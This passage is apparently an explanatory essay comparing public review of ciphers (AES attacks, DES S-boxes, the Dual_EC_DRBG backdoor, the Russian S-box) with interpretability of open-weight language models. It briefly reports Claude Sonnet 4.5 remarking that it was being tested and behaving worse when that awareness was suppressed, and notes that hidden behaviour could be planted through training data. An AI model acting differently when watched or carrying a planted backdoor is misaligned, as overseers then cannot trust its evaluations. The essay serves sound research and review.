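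The bound also doesn't cover attacks that work on other principles. The designers published one such attack, named after their earlier cipher Square. The attacker takes 256 messages that run through every value of one byte and are identical everywhere else. After three rounds, the XOR of all 256 values in each byte position is zero, whatever the key. The attacker can guess part of the last round key, work backwards, and reject the guess if the XOR is not zero. Extended versions of this attack are faster than trying every key when the cipher has up to six rounds, and this would be true with any S-box.

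Daemen and Rijmen therefore started from six rounds, the most that any known attack could break, and added four as a safety margin. They chose four partly because two rounds are enough to make every bit of the grid depend on every bit from two rounds earlier, so four more rounds amount to an extra complete mixing at each end of the cipher. They admitted that the margin was a judgement, since it is "impossible to make non-speculative statements on things unknown".

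### What counts as a break

Daemen and Rijmen count any attack faster than trying every key as a break, whereas the SKIPJACK reviewers looked for attacks that were much faster. By Daemen and Rijmen's standard, an attack on AES-128 that needed 2¹²⁰ encryptions would break it, although nobody could carry the attack out. Such a strict definition gives early warning, and it lets people settle by calculation whether a cipher is broken, even if they disagree about how much the break matters.

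By this definition, AES is broken. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) described the first attack that recovers the key of full AES-128 with less work than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. The attack still goes through every key, but it computes only some of the rounds for each one, which reduces the work to the equivalent of 2¹²⁶·¹ encryptions. When The Register (2011) used the word "broken" in a headline, readers complained, and the editors replied that cryptographers call a cipher broken if any attack on it is faster than brute force.

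The fastest attack in Mouha's review, a later refinement, takes 2¹²⁵·⁸⁷ encryptions. A billion computers that each try a billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to search every key, and about 2.5 trillion years to complete the refined attack. Mouha still counts the saving as a weakness, because it does not apply to every cipher of the same size.

Daemen and Rijmen had set a stricter goal, that no attack should work better against their cipher than against most possible ciphers with the same block and key lengths. They included related-key attacks, in which the attacker sees messages encrypted under several unknown keys and knows how the keys are related, and thought such an attack very unlikely to succeed. Their claim was precise enough for outsiders to disprove, and ten years later *Related-key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (Biryukov and Khovratovich,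 2009) did so with related-key attacks on both versions with longer keys. The attack on AES-256 needs 2⁹⁹·⁵ steps, far fewer than the 2²⁵⁶ needed to try every key. The practical damage is small because software that picks each key at random is not exposed to these attacks.

### The record of attacks

Cryptanalysts measure how close an attack comes to breaking the full cipher by trying it on versions with fewer rounds. The following figures for AES-128 come from the designers' proposal, Mouha's review, the biclique paper and *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026).

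| Attack | Rounds reached | Work, in encryptions | 16-byte messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square attack, 1999 proposal | 6 of 10 | 2⁷² | 2³² |
| Meet-in-the-middle attack, 2013 | 7 of 10 | 2⁹⁹ | 2¹⁰⁵ |
| The same, as improved in 2026 | 7 of 10 | 2⁸⁹·³ to 2⁹¹·⁴ | 2¹⁰⁵ |
| Biclique attack, 2011 | 10 of 10 | 2¹²⁶·¹ | 2⁸⁸ |
| Refined biclique attack | 10 of 10 | 2¹²⁵·⁸⁷ | 2⁷² |

When NIST chose the AES cipher in 2000, it noted attacks on six or seven of the ten rounds. Mouha found that this still held in 2021, excluding biclique attacks. In an August conference talk, Sun, List and Zhang (2026) again put the limit at seven rounds for attackers who can choose the messages. Cryptographers disagree on how large a safety margin should be, and Mouha mentions one who suggested running AES with fewer rounds.

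*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, made the seven-round attack 200 to 800 times faster. The 2013 attack compares encrypted data with a huge precomputed table and must try all 256 values of one key byte for each comparison. The model found that the unknown byte changes the data in a simple way because the S-box is based on inversion. If d is a value on the precomputed side and s is the unknown byte, the matching value on the other side is s² · d⁻¹ ⊕ s, where ⊕ stands for XOR. The model then found a fingerprint of the data that does not depend on s, so one comparison replaces 256. The attack is still impractical, since transferring the necessary messages alone would take about 20 trillion years at a terabyte per second.

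The rule that lets reviewers recompute the S-box also helped an attacker, 27 years after the designers explained it. The designers had warned that simple algebra could help attackers. Because the attack is also public, everyone who relies on AES can take it into account.

In its early runs, Claude Mythos Preview gave up, reporting that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence", and the researchers had to urge it several times to continue. Human experts may reason the same way. If so, a decade without a published attack is weaker evidence of a cipher's security than it seems, because some experts never looked for one.

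Attacks need review as well. The model found the improvement in about a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. Nobody can run the whole attack, so they tested parts of it. On seven-round AES, they recovered all 50 planted keys after skipping the two stages that require too much computation to run. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) questions whether the speed-up would remain once the details were fully worked out, but still describes the result as real progress.

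### Why publication helped

Publishing AES would have achieved much less if reviewers had been unable to understand its design. AES is deliberately built so that nobody can predict what it will do to a message without running it. But its description is short, and every round repeats the same four steps, so reviewers can prove something about one round and use it to prove a result about four rounds. A large neural network also repeats a few kinds of operation, but each layer has its own weights, so a finding about one layer may not hold for the next.

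The stated reasons gave reviewers specific claims to test. They could prove some of them, such as the count of 25 active S-boxes. The designers' confidence about related-key attacks turned out to be misplaced. The strict definition of a break also helped, because people who disagreed about whether the biclique attack deserved a headline could still compare the computation it required with that of trying every key. AI developers have no comparable standard for deciding whether a language model that gives harmful advice one time in a million has failed.

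Users also need to know that the cipher they run is the one that reviewers studied. NIST accepts as AES any program that gives the same output as the standard for the same key and input. If the sender's or recipient's program is wrong, the recipient will usually see garbage. NIST also runs a testing programme for products, but test vectors cover only a sample of inputs, so they cannot rule out a program that misbehaves on one rare message. Open weights compare quite well here, because people who download a model can check that their file is identical to the one the developer released, though customers of a hosting service usually have to trust the host.

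A device running the right algorithm can still leak its key through the time or power it uses. NIST considered such leaks during the competition, but the prevailing view was that table lookups were safe from timing attacks. On processors that keep recently used data in a fast cache, however, the time a lookup takes can depend on the key. Mouha reports that an attacker who can measure this time may recover the key from a vulnerable program within minutes. This was the most practical attack, although years of public study had concentrated on the cipher's mathematics.

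Even a long public review therefore gives evidence of security, not proof. Researchers have publicly attacked AES for more than 25 years, and the NSA has tested it without publishing the work. HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, had passed two years of expert review in another NIST competition. Claude Mythos Preview then took about 60 hours to find an attack that halved HAWK's effective key length. According to Cryptography Engineering, the attack came from using experts' existing tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

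## Ciphers published with unexplained numbers

Daemen and Rijmen could give a reason for every number in AES. Other designers have published complete cipher specifications without giving their reasons, which left reviewers in much the same position as someone who downloads a model's weights.

### The tables in DES

A team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA. The US government adopted it in 1977 and published the whole algorithm. DES scrambles a 64-bit message in 16 rounds under a 56-bit key, and every round uses eight S-boxes. Each S-box takes six bits and returns four, so it has 64 four-bit entries. The eight tables together fill 256 bytes, the same as the single table in AES.

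The S-boxes are lookup tables, and they are the only part of DES that isn't linear. If each of their output bits had been the XOR of some input bits, anyone could have broken the cipher by solving easy equations. The tables were therefore the natural place to look for a secret weakness, and IBM did not explain how it had filled them. A member of the design team recalled years later that many people had suspected a "trap door" (Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*). In 1976 a group at Stanford worked backwards from the tables and recovered several of the design rules, but no attack had yet been published that would have explained what the rules were for.

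The explanation emerged in 1990, when Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* presented the attack that compares pairs of related messages. It broke a version of DES with eight rounds in a few minutes on a PC, and it was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds. Their later paper, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, extended the attack to all 16 rounds, but this version works only if a machine holding the key encrypts 2⁴⁷ messages chosen by the attacker. According to an old version of Wikipedia's *Data Encryption Standard*, the tables resisted the attack much better than random ones would have, which strongly suggested that IBM had known about it.

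Coppersmith confirmed this in 1994. The IBM team had known the technique since 1974 and called it the "T attack". After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a method that works against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

Anyone can now check the tables against Coppersmith's criteria. For any given difference between two inputs to an S-box, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and one criterion allows at most eight of them to produce the same output difference. An attacker's prediction at that S-box is therefore right at most one time in four. Other criteria make a difference spread to more S-boxes in the neighbouring rounds. The attacker's best remaining option is a pattern that involves three adjacent S-boxes in every second round, and the designers arranged the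 tables to make this pattern unlikely too. Its probability each time is 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir's attack on full DES needs the pattern to occur six times in succession, over 12 rounds. This happens about once in 1.6 × 10¹⁴ attempts, which is roughly the 2⁴⁷ messages the attack requires.

The criteria explain a lot, but they are only conditions that the tables meet, so nobody can use them to recompute each entry, as the formula for the AES S-box allows. A reader can confirm that the tables resist differential cryptanalysis, but not that the designers had no other purpose. Coppersmith also had an interest in defending his own team's work.

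One criterion on his list prevents any single output bit from being too close to an XOR of input bits. A stronger version, covering combinations of output bits, would have given DES more protection against linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui had only just developed. As far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had not required the stronger version. Outside reviewers might have suggested it in 1977 if they had seen the list.

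### Two points on a curve

The designers' unexplained choices in DES turned out to strengthen the cipher, unlike those in Dual_EC_DRBG, a pseudorandom number generator. Such a generator stretches a little true randomness into a long sequence of numbers. Computers use these sequences to make secret keys, so an attacker who can predict the sequence can work out the keys without breaking any cipher. NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG in June 2006. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) recounts that the NSA had supplied the design, although the standard did not mention this.

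The generator uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Adding a point Q to itself s times gives the point sQ. A computer can calculate sQ quickly even if s is enormous, but working back from Q and sQ to s is extremely hard. The standard fixed two points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it does two things:

1. It calculates sQ and outputs the x-coordinate of that point, without the first 16 bits.
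2. It calculates sP and uses the x-coordinate of that point as its next secret number.

On this curve, P is always a multiple of Q, so P = dQ for some number d. Anyone who knows d can turn an output into the generator's next secret number. The attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, which reveals the point sQ, and then multiplies it by d. The result is d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, and its x-coordinate is the next secret number. For example, if d is 5 and s is 7, the attacker recovers 7Q and calculates 5 × 7Q = 35Q, which equals 7P because P = 5Q. The attacker can then predict every later output without learning s.

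Outsiders cannot realistically calculate d from P and Q. But whoever chose the points could have picked d first and derived one point from the other. The standard did not say where the points came from.

### A warning that could not settle the matter

Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, described this attack in August 2007 in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They tested it with a point Q they had made themselves, so they knew the secret number. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's internal state. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer held the secret number for the official points.

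Bruce Schneier brought the warning to a wider audience that November in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*. NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the generator in its standard. Both sides accepted the mathematics but disagreed about what to do when a backdoor was possible and outsiders could not tell whether anyone had the key to it.

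Analysis could not show whether the NSA had engineered the weakness, but documents later supplied evidence. In September 2013, newspapers reported on classified NSA memos that appeared to confirm that it had. Emails released in 2014 showed that NIST's John Kelsey had asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, told him that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key is the secret needed for the attack. Johnson added that a more open procedure could have produced Q, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and did not allow him to discuss it publicly.

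Bernstein and colleagues write that d is still not publicly known. To test the attack on real software, they and other researchers had to replace the official points with ones for which they knew d. They could then recover the internal state of one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library in about two and a half seconds.

Publishing the specification helped reviewers find faults, but for six years it did not protect users who relied on the standard rather than on cryptographers' opinion of it. Three researchers objected to the generator's biased output before NIST issued the standard, and Shumow and Ferguson warned the public 14 months after its release. By the end of 2007, cryptographers generally considered the generator discredited. But dozens of commercial libraries still offered it in 2013, and BSAFE used it by default. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it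 the default. The standard explained how users could generate their own points, which would have removed the danger, but NIST would not certify products that used them. Matthew Green's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) notes that RSA warned developers on 19 September 2013 not to use the generator. NIST later dropped it from the standard.

### The Russian table

Russia adopted the hash function Streebog in 2012 and the cipher Kuznyechik in 2015. Both use the same S-box, a table of 256 bytes, which their designers published with very little explanation. One of the designers, Vasily Shishkin, said in a 2013 talk that they preferred to find tables by random search. Tables found this way are not the strongest available, but they lack an obvious mathematical structure that attackers could exploit.

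In August 2015, Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko announced in *The Secret Structure of the S-Box of Streebog* that the table did have a structure, with components that were "puzzling from a cryptographic perspective". Their 2016 paper, *Reverse-Engineering the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznyechik and STRIBOBr1*, explained how they had found it. The table could be built from smaller tables that each handle four bits, with linear steps before and after that hide the arrangement. Perrin and Udovenko then found a completely different description based on logarithms. Neither description seemed a natural way to build an S-box, and it was unclear why both worked.

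Perrin (2019), in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, found a simpler structure that accounts for both. It uses the same kind of byte arithmetic as AES, in which adding or multiplying any two of 16 special bytes gives one of the same 16. Multiplying the 15 non-zero special bytes by a non-zero byte produces a group of 15 bytes, and 17 such groups cover every non-zero byte exactly once. For 16 of these groups, the outputs are a fixed byte XORed with each of the 15 non-zero special bytes. For example, the inputs 0x02 and 0x2d belong to a group whose outputs have the fixed byte 0xdc. The table turns 0x02 into 0xdd, which is 0xdc XOR 0x01, and 0x2d into 0x01, which is 0xdc XOR 0xdd. Both 0x01 and 0xdd are special bytes.

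There are about 2¹⁶⁸⁴ reversible tables of this size, and only about 2⁸²·⁶ of them have the structure that Perrin found, so a table drawn at random has about a 1 in 2¹⁶⁰¹ chance of having it. In his plain-language account, *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, Perrin compares this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

### Chance or design?

The designers deny building any structure into the table. Shishkin and Marshalko (2018), in *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, told the international standards body ISO that the table came from a pseudorandom search in 2007. They listed five criteria, including resistance to differential and linear attacks. When delegates from several countries asked for an explanation in April 2019, Shishkin said the designers had not known about the structure and would have changed the table if they had. He also argued that people can find some pattern in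 almost any S-box, according to Yoshida and Hammell (2019), in *Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog*.

His point about patterns is a reasonable objection to calculating the odds of a structure after finding it, but a counting argument meets the objection because it doesn't rely on any particular pattern. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ computer programs are 1,000 bits long or shorter, so fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ tables can be generated by a program that short. The chance that a random table is one of them is less than 1 in 2⁶⁸³. Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian (2019), in *Anomalies and Vector Space Search*, develop this kind of argument and conclude that several of the designers' claims are "factually incorrect". Perrin reports that in October 2019 the table's alleged designer still maintained that it was random and said he had lost the program that generated it.

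The choice of this structure is much harder to explain. A plain logarithm would have given somewhat better resistance to differential and linear attacks, and Perrin could not think of a good reason for the more complicated version. In *Cryptanalyzing a Pair of Russian Encryption Algorithms* (2019), Schneier called the table "almost certainly an intentional backdoor". Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli cryptographer at the ISO meeting, did not think the designers had planted a backdoor, but wanted to know what the structure meant for security. Shishkin told the meeting that it would be "dumb" to weaken algorithms that protect Russia's own classified information. The cryptographer Tanja Lange answered that the US had recommended Dual_EC_DRBG for government use too.

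The structure is worrying because cryptographers already know how to build a backdoor from a related one. If an S-box turns sets made by XOR into other sets made by XOR, an attacker can follow those sets through the cipher, since mixing in a key only shifts them. The Russian table's output sets are made by XOR, but its input sets are made by multiplication. Streebog's next step uses the same arithmetic as the table and interacts with both kinds of set, which Perrin considered unwise. Kuznyechik uses different arithmetic at that point, so the sets do not seem to carry over in the same way.

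Perrin found no attack on either algorithm and left the question open for Streebog. *On the Impossibility of an Invariant Attack on Kuznyechik* (2023) found that the structure did not help with one other type of attack. In slides for a Russian conference in 2025, Ivanov, Marchalko and colleagues, including Shishkin, wrote that the discoveries had not led to any new or better attack. But the discoveries had made the table faster to compute, cutting the basic logical operations needed from 681 in 2016 to 169 in 2023. The slides come from the algorithms' defenders, but an opponent who had an attack could easily have demonstrated it.

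ISO's experts delayed Kuznyechik for six months of further study. ISO/IEC (2021) amended the relevant standard to add the cipher SM4 but not Kuznyechik. Perrin advises against using either Russian algorithm until the designers explain the whole design. He thinks users need to settle only whether the structure could lead to attacks, not whether it is a backdoor.

### Nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers

Designers can avoid some of this suspicion by taking their constants from a source they could not have influenced. Cryptographers call these nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers, after the magician who shows the audience an empty sleeve. NIST's hash function SHA-256, for instance, begins with eight constants taken from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers. Anyone can check that the first constant, 6a09e667 in hexadecimal, is the first 32 bits of the fractional part of the square root of 2 (1.41421356…).

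A similar approach would have helped with Dual_EC_DRBG. If NIST had derived Q from a public phrase by a fixed procedure, the designers would have had great difficulty learning d. Johnson mentions an alternative of roughly this kind in his email.

The method still leaves the designer some freedom, because the designer chooses the recipe. The constants could come from square roots or cube roots, or from the digits of π or e, and they could use the first digits or later ones. Twenty such choices with two options each give about a million recipes, most of which would look innocent. A designer who secretly knows of a weakness that affects one set of constants in a million could try them all and expect to find about one weak set. So a recipe is more convincing if it leaves few choices open, as when Daemen and Rijmen took the first suitable pattern in a textbook's list.

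Numbers chosen honestly can still make a cipher weak. If IBM had filled the DES tables from the digits of π, nobody would have suspected a trap door, but the tables would probably have been much easier to attack with differential cryptanalysis. A published reason can show that the numbers are strong as well as honestly chosen, so the rule behind the AES S-box was more reassuring than random digits would have been.

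### Unexplained numbers in a trained model

AI developers cannot take a model's weights from the square roots of primes, because a model works only if its weights come from training. The nearest equivalent would be a training run that outsiders can verify.

The cryptographic cases are discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a model from its weights alone, because models are so much larger. The Russian table has 256 entries, and specialists needed about three years after Streebog's adoption to find any structure in it and about seven to find the simplest known one. Kimi K3 has about 11 billion times as many numbers. The comparison is not entirely fair, since reviewers can also study a model's behaviour and may be satisfied with much less than a complete formula. But the cryptographers had advantages too, since they could list every input and output of the table and measure its strength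 precisely.

Unexplained numbers are less suspicious in a model than in a cipher. IBM had reasons for its numbers and withheld them, and the Russian designers say they lost the program that would support their account. Training sets a model's weights, so reviewers can infer almost nothing about the developers' honesty from the lack of an explanation.

For the same reason, reviewers cannot easily tell when a pattern in the weights was intended. Perrin could infer that the Russian table was deliberately structured because he knew what random tables look like. A trained model's weights will contain structure anyway, so a reviewer who finds an unexpected pattern would have to know which patterns an honest training run produces, and no simple formula describes them. Someone could plant a hidden behaviour through their choice of training examples, without setting any weight by hand.

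Perrin's advice to avoid algorithms with unexplained numbers is practical in cryptography because users can switch to AES, whose designers explained theirs. The same rule would exclude every large language model, open or closed. Shumow and Ferguson could also tell users which secret to worry about and how to remove the risk by generating a new Q. Someone who distrusts a model's weights usually can't identify such a secret, and can't replace the doubtful numbers without changing what the model does.

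## How much of a trained model can be explained from its weights

Nobody can read trillions of weights one by one, but people who download them can experiment on the model in ways a company's website does not allow. Interpretability researchers use this access to work out how a model produces its answers. They have explained a few tiny networks almost completely, and they can sometimes explain part of what a large model does with a particular prompt.

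### What people can do with the weights

The table lists what the weights permit, roughly from the shallowest use to the deepest.

| Operation | What it involves | With black-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Send any input, as often as one likes | Yes, within the company's prices, limits and filters |
| Record activity | Save the activations at every layer | No, though some services return the probabilities of likely next words |
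| Compute gradients | Calculate how much the output would change if one internal number changed slightly | No; testers can only estimate how the output responds to changes in the input |
| Change parts | Switch off a neuron or replace an activation, then watch the output | No |
| Retrain | Continue training on new examples | Sometimes, through a service that keeps the weights hidden |
| Explain | Work out which calculation produces a behaviour | Only by guessing from the behaviour |

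A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to one weight. In a network that computes w × input, raising w by 0.01 raises the output for an input of 2 by 0.02, so the gradient is 2. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the gradients for all of them, which takes a few times as long as running the model.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) works out how much access different kinds of research need. A closed model is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, but it is a poor basis for measuring how often the behaviour occurs. For example, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one test of recognising prime numbers shifted by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Open weights stay fixed. They also let a doctor see the probability a model gives each possible diagnosis, whereas a closed model's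 stated confidence may not match those probabilities.

Michaelov and colleagues rule out closed models for research on internal mechanisms. They say open weights are "sometimes" sufficient, since some questions also require the training data or code. This research also requires expensive equipment. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

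### A network that adds

The best-known complete explanation of a trained network is in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The network does only addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37 because 150 is 37 past a full turn. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those pairs right and the others wrong, as if it had only memorised the training pairs. After much longer training, it began to get the others right too.

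By studying the weights, the researchers found that the network had come to treat numbers as angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then adds a and b in three steps:

1. It looks up a and b in a table of weights, which gives cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These are the positions of the two numbers on a circle.
2. Its middle layers multiply these values to get the position of the sum, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine. A sum larger than 113 simply goes round the circle again.
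3. Its last layer gives every possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, so the correct answer scores highest.

For 100 + 50, subtracting the correct answer, 37, leaves 113, which is a full turn and has a cosine of 1. With k = 1, the wrong answer 36 scores 0.998, almost as high. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k, and a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one value scores much lower at the others.

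Nobody had programmed any of this. The researchers recognised it because the lookup table consisted almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies. They tested the idea by removing frequencies one at a time. The network's answers got worse when they removed any of the five, but not when they removed others.

Among trained networks, this is the closest parallel to recomputing the AES S-box. But Daemen and Rijmen's rule gives all 256 entries exactly, while the trigonometry fits the network's weights only approximately. It also may not fit another network, because other training runs end up with different frequencies, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that similar networks sometimes learn a different procedure.

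The researchers also had advantages that reviewers of a language model lack. They knew the right answer to every sum, and a computer could quickly check all 12,769, so they didn't need the explanation to tell whether the network added correctly. The network also had only a little over 200,000 weights, while Kimi K3 has more than ten million times as many.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

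People can disagree about whether an explanation like this is complete. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a way to measure completeness. They use the explanation to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy, then judge the explanation by the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees.

Their networks had to pick the largest number in a short list. If the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. A shorter proof must cover many lists at once, which requires a reason why the network handles them the same way. The reason here is that larger numbers receive more "attention", a weighting that determines which parts of the input a network draws on,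 and the network then copies the number with the most attention to its output. A proof can therefore check how much more attention larger numbers receive and how reliably the copying works, without going through every list.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for proving guarantees about the performance of 151 networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate explanations led to stronger guarantees. But short proofs tended to guarantee lower performance than the networks achieved. The weights followed a simple pattern with small irregular errors. These errors mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof that does not account for them individually has to assume the worst case at every step, and those assumptions add up.

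Daemen and Rijmen did not have to deal with such errors in their proof about trails in AES. Gross and colleagues struggled with them in single-layer networks, and a large language model has dozens of layers.

### Finding concepts in a model's activity

Researchers can only partly explain large models. In late 2025, the home page of Anthropic's interpretability team, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, stated that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The team and others have developed tools that each reveal something about a model's activity.

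The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers record a model's activations on examples that people have labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe scores a new request by taking a weighted sum of its activations. Probes take little compute, but they find only what researchers thought to look for. A probe may also pick up something that merely accompanies the label, such as rude language. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

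A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to find concepts that nobody has listed in advance. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then name each pattern based on the texts that trigger it most strongly, often using an AI model to read them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues built a dictionary of 34 million patterns for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One pattern responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.

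Claude could name every London borough, but even in that dictionary the researchers found patterns for only about 60% of them. Rewriting activations as dictionary patterns also loses information. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from a 16-million-pattern dictionary. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

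The names are also uncertain. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards a sparse autoencoder for rebuilding activations, whether or not a person can make sense of its patterns. A name that fits the texts people looked at may fail on new ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more basic warning. Its title refers to an experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper collects similar results from AI, in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, as statisticians do.

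*GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* (March 2025) reports how Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. These included jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) of kinds absent from the detectors' training data. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar kinds. A detector that used about 20 dictionary patterns did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on new ones, and no single pattern could fit even the training examples. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. The result is mixed for a reviewer, because the probe was the better detector but does not explain what makes a request harmful.

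Researchers use steering vectors to test whether a pattern in a model's activations affects its behaviour. They subtract the average activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set, and add the difference to the model's activations as it runs. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda drew on Anthropic's work with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose output often included remarks that it was being tested. Anthropic's staff used steering to suppress these remarks, and the model then behaved worse in some tests. However, strong enough steering garbles a model's text, and a vector can also change behaviours other than the one researchers want to study.

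### Tracing how an answer arises

Circuit tracing goes further and is meant to show how one internal step leads to the next. Anthropic's researchers presented it in March 2025 in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues). The researchers start with a prompt and the model's answer, and produce a graph of the patterns that contributed to the answer.

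When Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a "Texas" pattern becoming active before the model answered "Austin". The researchers then replaced that pattern with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is a strong test because a wrong explanation would probably have predicted the wrong change.

Anthropic built the graph from a substitute network, which it trained to imitate the original model using more readable parts. It did so because circuits built from sparse autoencoder patterns can become unmanageably large. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this happens because each pattern combines a great many neurons. Šekrst and Geld object that the graph explains the substitute first, and explains the original only as far as the two work in the same way. They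 accept that the Sacramento test reduces this worry, since the answer came from the original model.

The substitute chose the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on which prompts they chose and what satisfied them, so it does not mean they understood a quarter of the model. Even the successful graphs captured only part of the calculation, and a person could need hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words.

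In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model that would be easier to trace. They forced nearly all the weights to stay at zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections, which a person can follow. They traced one task, closing a quotation in a computer program with the same kind of mark that opened it, to a handful of parts. Some detect a quotation mark and register whether it is single or double, and an attention step carries that information to the place where the quotation ends. The model could still do the task when the researchers disabled everything else, and failed when they disabled these parts.

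Across such tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The approach resembles that of AES's designers, who kept the cipher simple so that others could analyse it. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

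### Turning activity into text

In 2026 researchers increasingly used AI models to read activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two modified copies of a model. The first copy writes a few short passages about an activation, and the second estimates the activation from those passages alone. Training rewards the first copy when the estimate is close to the original activation.

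The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. They also helped solve a problem with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Russian appeared in the text readouts long before the reply began, which led the team to suspect a fault in the training data. The team then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

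The readouts contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the system named a source that the passage did not mention. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several points in a text are more often true. But researchers can check only claims about the text, because they have nothing to compare with claims about the model's internal processing.

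Šekrst and Geld think the scoring is flawed. Under the definition in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an explanation is good if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it. An explanation could meet that standard by identifying the activation, as a fingerprint identifies a person, without describing what the activation does. They apply this objection to one of the paper's main findings, that readouts referred to testing in transcripts where Claude had not mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that such references became less common when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same would happen if the activation merely registered that a prompt looked artificial.

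Causal tests partly support the readouts. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the readout to refer to a mouse, converted the edit back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

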